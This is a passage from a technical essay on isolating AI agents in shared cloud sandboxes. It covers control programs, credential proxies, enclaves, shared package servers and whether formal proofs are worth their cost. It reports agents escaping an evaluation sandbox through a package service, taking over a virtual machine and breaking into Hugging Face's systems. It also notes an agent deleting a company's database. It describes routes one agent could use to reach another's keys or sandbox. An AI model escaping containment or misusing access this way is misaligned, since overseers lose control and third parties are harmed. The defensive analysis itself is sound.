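The control program is also a valuable target, because it has authority over all the guests. On Amazon's cloud, it might be allowed to attach any disk in the operator's account to any instance. If A takes over the program, perhaps through a bug in how it reads job results, A can ask for B's disk to be attached to its own instance, and Amazon's systems would treat the request as legitimate. On seL4, a system with a fixed set of guests can run without such a program after start-up, but an agent platform keeps creating guests, so it would need a control program that holds the untyped memory they are made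 from.

There is little published evidence about these programs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared sandboxes but left out attacks on these programs because they assumed that the operator trusts the infrastructure.

Operators can limit the damage by giving each customer a separate cloud account and running a separate control program in each. A wrong lookup then fails because one customer's control program has no permission to open another's repository. The control program should also treat everything a guest returns as hostile input, or pass it on without interpreting it.

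### Credentials inside the sandbox

Isolation stops B from reading A's API key, but an attacker who controls A can still read the key, misuse it, and send it anywhere A can connect to.

A proxy outside the guest can keep the key and add it to approved requests, as in OpenAI's hosted containers. But if one proxy holds two customers' keys, it must identify which agent sent each request. If it relies on a "customer" field in the message, one agent can enter the other customer's name and the proxy will attach that customer's key. The proxy should identify the sender by the virtual network card or channel through which the request arrived, which an agent can't forge if the isolation layer works. On the WebAssembly stack, the proxy should also run in a separate process from the guests, because a single compiler fault could expose every key in a process they share.

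Amazon also offers *Nitro Enclaves*, isolated environments within an instance that can hold a key where the instance's own software can't reach it. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) warns that attackers can target an enclave from the parent instance, which is where the agent would run. Even a flawless enclave only prevents the key from being copied. If it signs every request it receives, A can get it to sign a request to delete the customer's data. The enclave needs rules about what to sign, and the outside company should limit what each key permits.

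### The package server

Both agents may send requests to the package server S and receive files from it. In the notation used for noninterference, the policy contains

A → S, S → A, B → S and S → B.

A may therefore influence B through S. The theorem still rules out a direct route, but it allows S to pass on anything, even every byte it receives. If A can upload a file that B later installs, A can run code in B's sandbox. The shared network components on seL4 create the same kind of path, so the table lists them as part of the boundary.

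The server may also have its own internet connection to fetch new packages. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations exploited flaws in the service that supplied their software packages, reached the public internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes that service as their main way out, although two agents had also gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox.

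A verified isolation layer might have prevented the takeover of the virtual machine, depending on where the fault was. It would have let the agents' requests through to the package service, because the operator had allowed them.

In the two-customer example, the operator could give each agent its own read-only package server. Another program could fill the servers in advance with a checked set of packages, so the servers need no internet connection. This removes the path between A and B and the path to the outside. However, an agent can't install a package outside that set, and someone has to keep the set up to date.

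### Is verification misplaced effort?

Arguably, the work on proofs has gone into the wrong layer. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a valid token, and OpenAI's agents got out through a permitted service. Attackers choose the easiest route, and a broad token is usually easier to exploit than a hypervisor. The Nitro Isolation Engine's proofs are 330,000 lines long, and the engineers who wrote them could have worked on narrower permissions and better monitoring instead.

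Some invented numbers show how strong this argument can be. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance per year of getting through the isolation layer and a 20% chance of succeeding by some other route, and the two are independent. The total risk is

1 − 0.99 × 0.80 = 20.8%.

If a proof cuts the first figure to 0.1%, the total falls only to 20.1%. But if better tokens and package servers have reduced the other routes to 1%, the same proof cuts the total by nearly half, from 2.0% to 1.1%.

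The calculation also understates the value of isolation, because the other defences depend on it. The proxy keeps a key secret only if A can't read the proxy's memory. A network filter works only if A can't send packets around it, and a log is useful only if A can't edit it. Code that breaks through the isolation layer can defeat all three.

A proved layer also narrows what the operator has to watch. If A might exploit an unknown fault in the hypervisor, any instruction it runs could start an attack, and nobody can review them all. If the proof's assumptions hold, A can affect the rest of the system only through its declared channels, which here are its network connection, its disk and a few values released to the hypervisor. The operator can then monitor those channels. The unproved parts still need attention, especially devices and the control program, and network monitoring won't detect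 a signal sent through a cache.

For an operator whose agents carry broad tokens, the critics are right about what to fix first, and that work may take only days. A cloud provider such as Amazon is in a different position because it has to prove the engine only once and then maintain the proofs, and every customer on Graviton5 benefits without extra configuration. The 1% in the example could grow as AI models get better at finding faults in compilers and kernels. So a provider that waits until isolation is the weakest layer may not have the years that a proof has usually taken.
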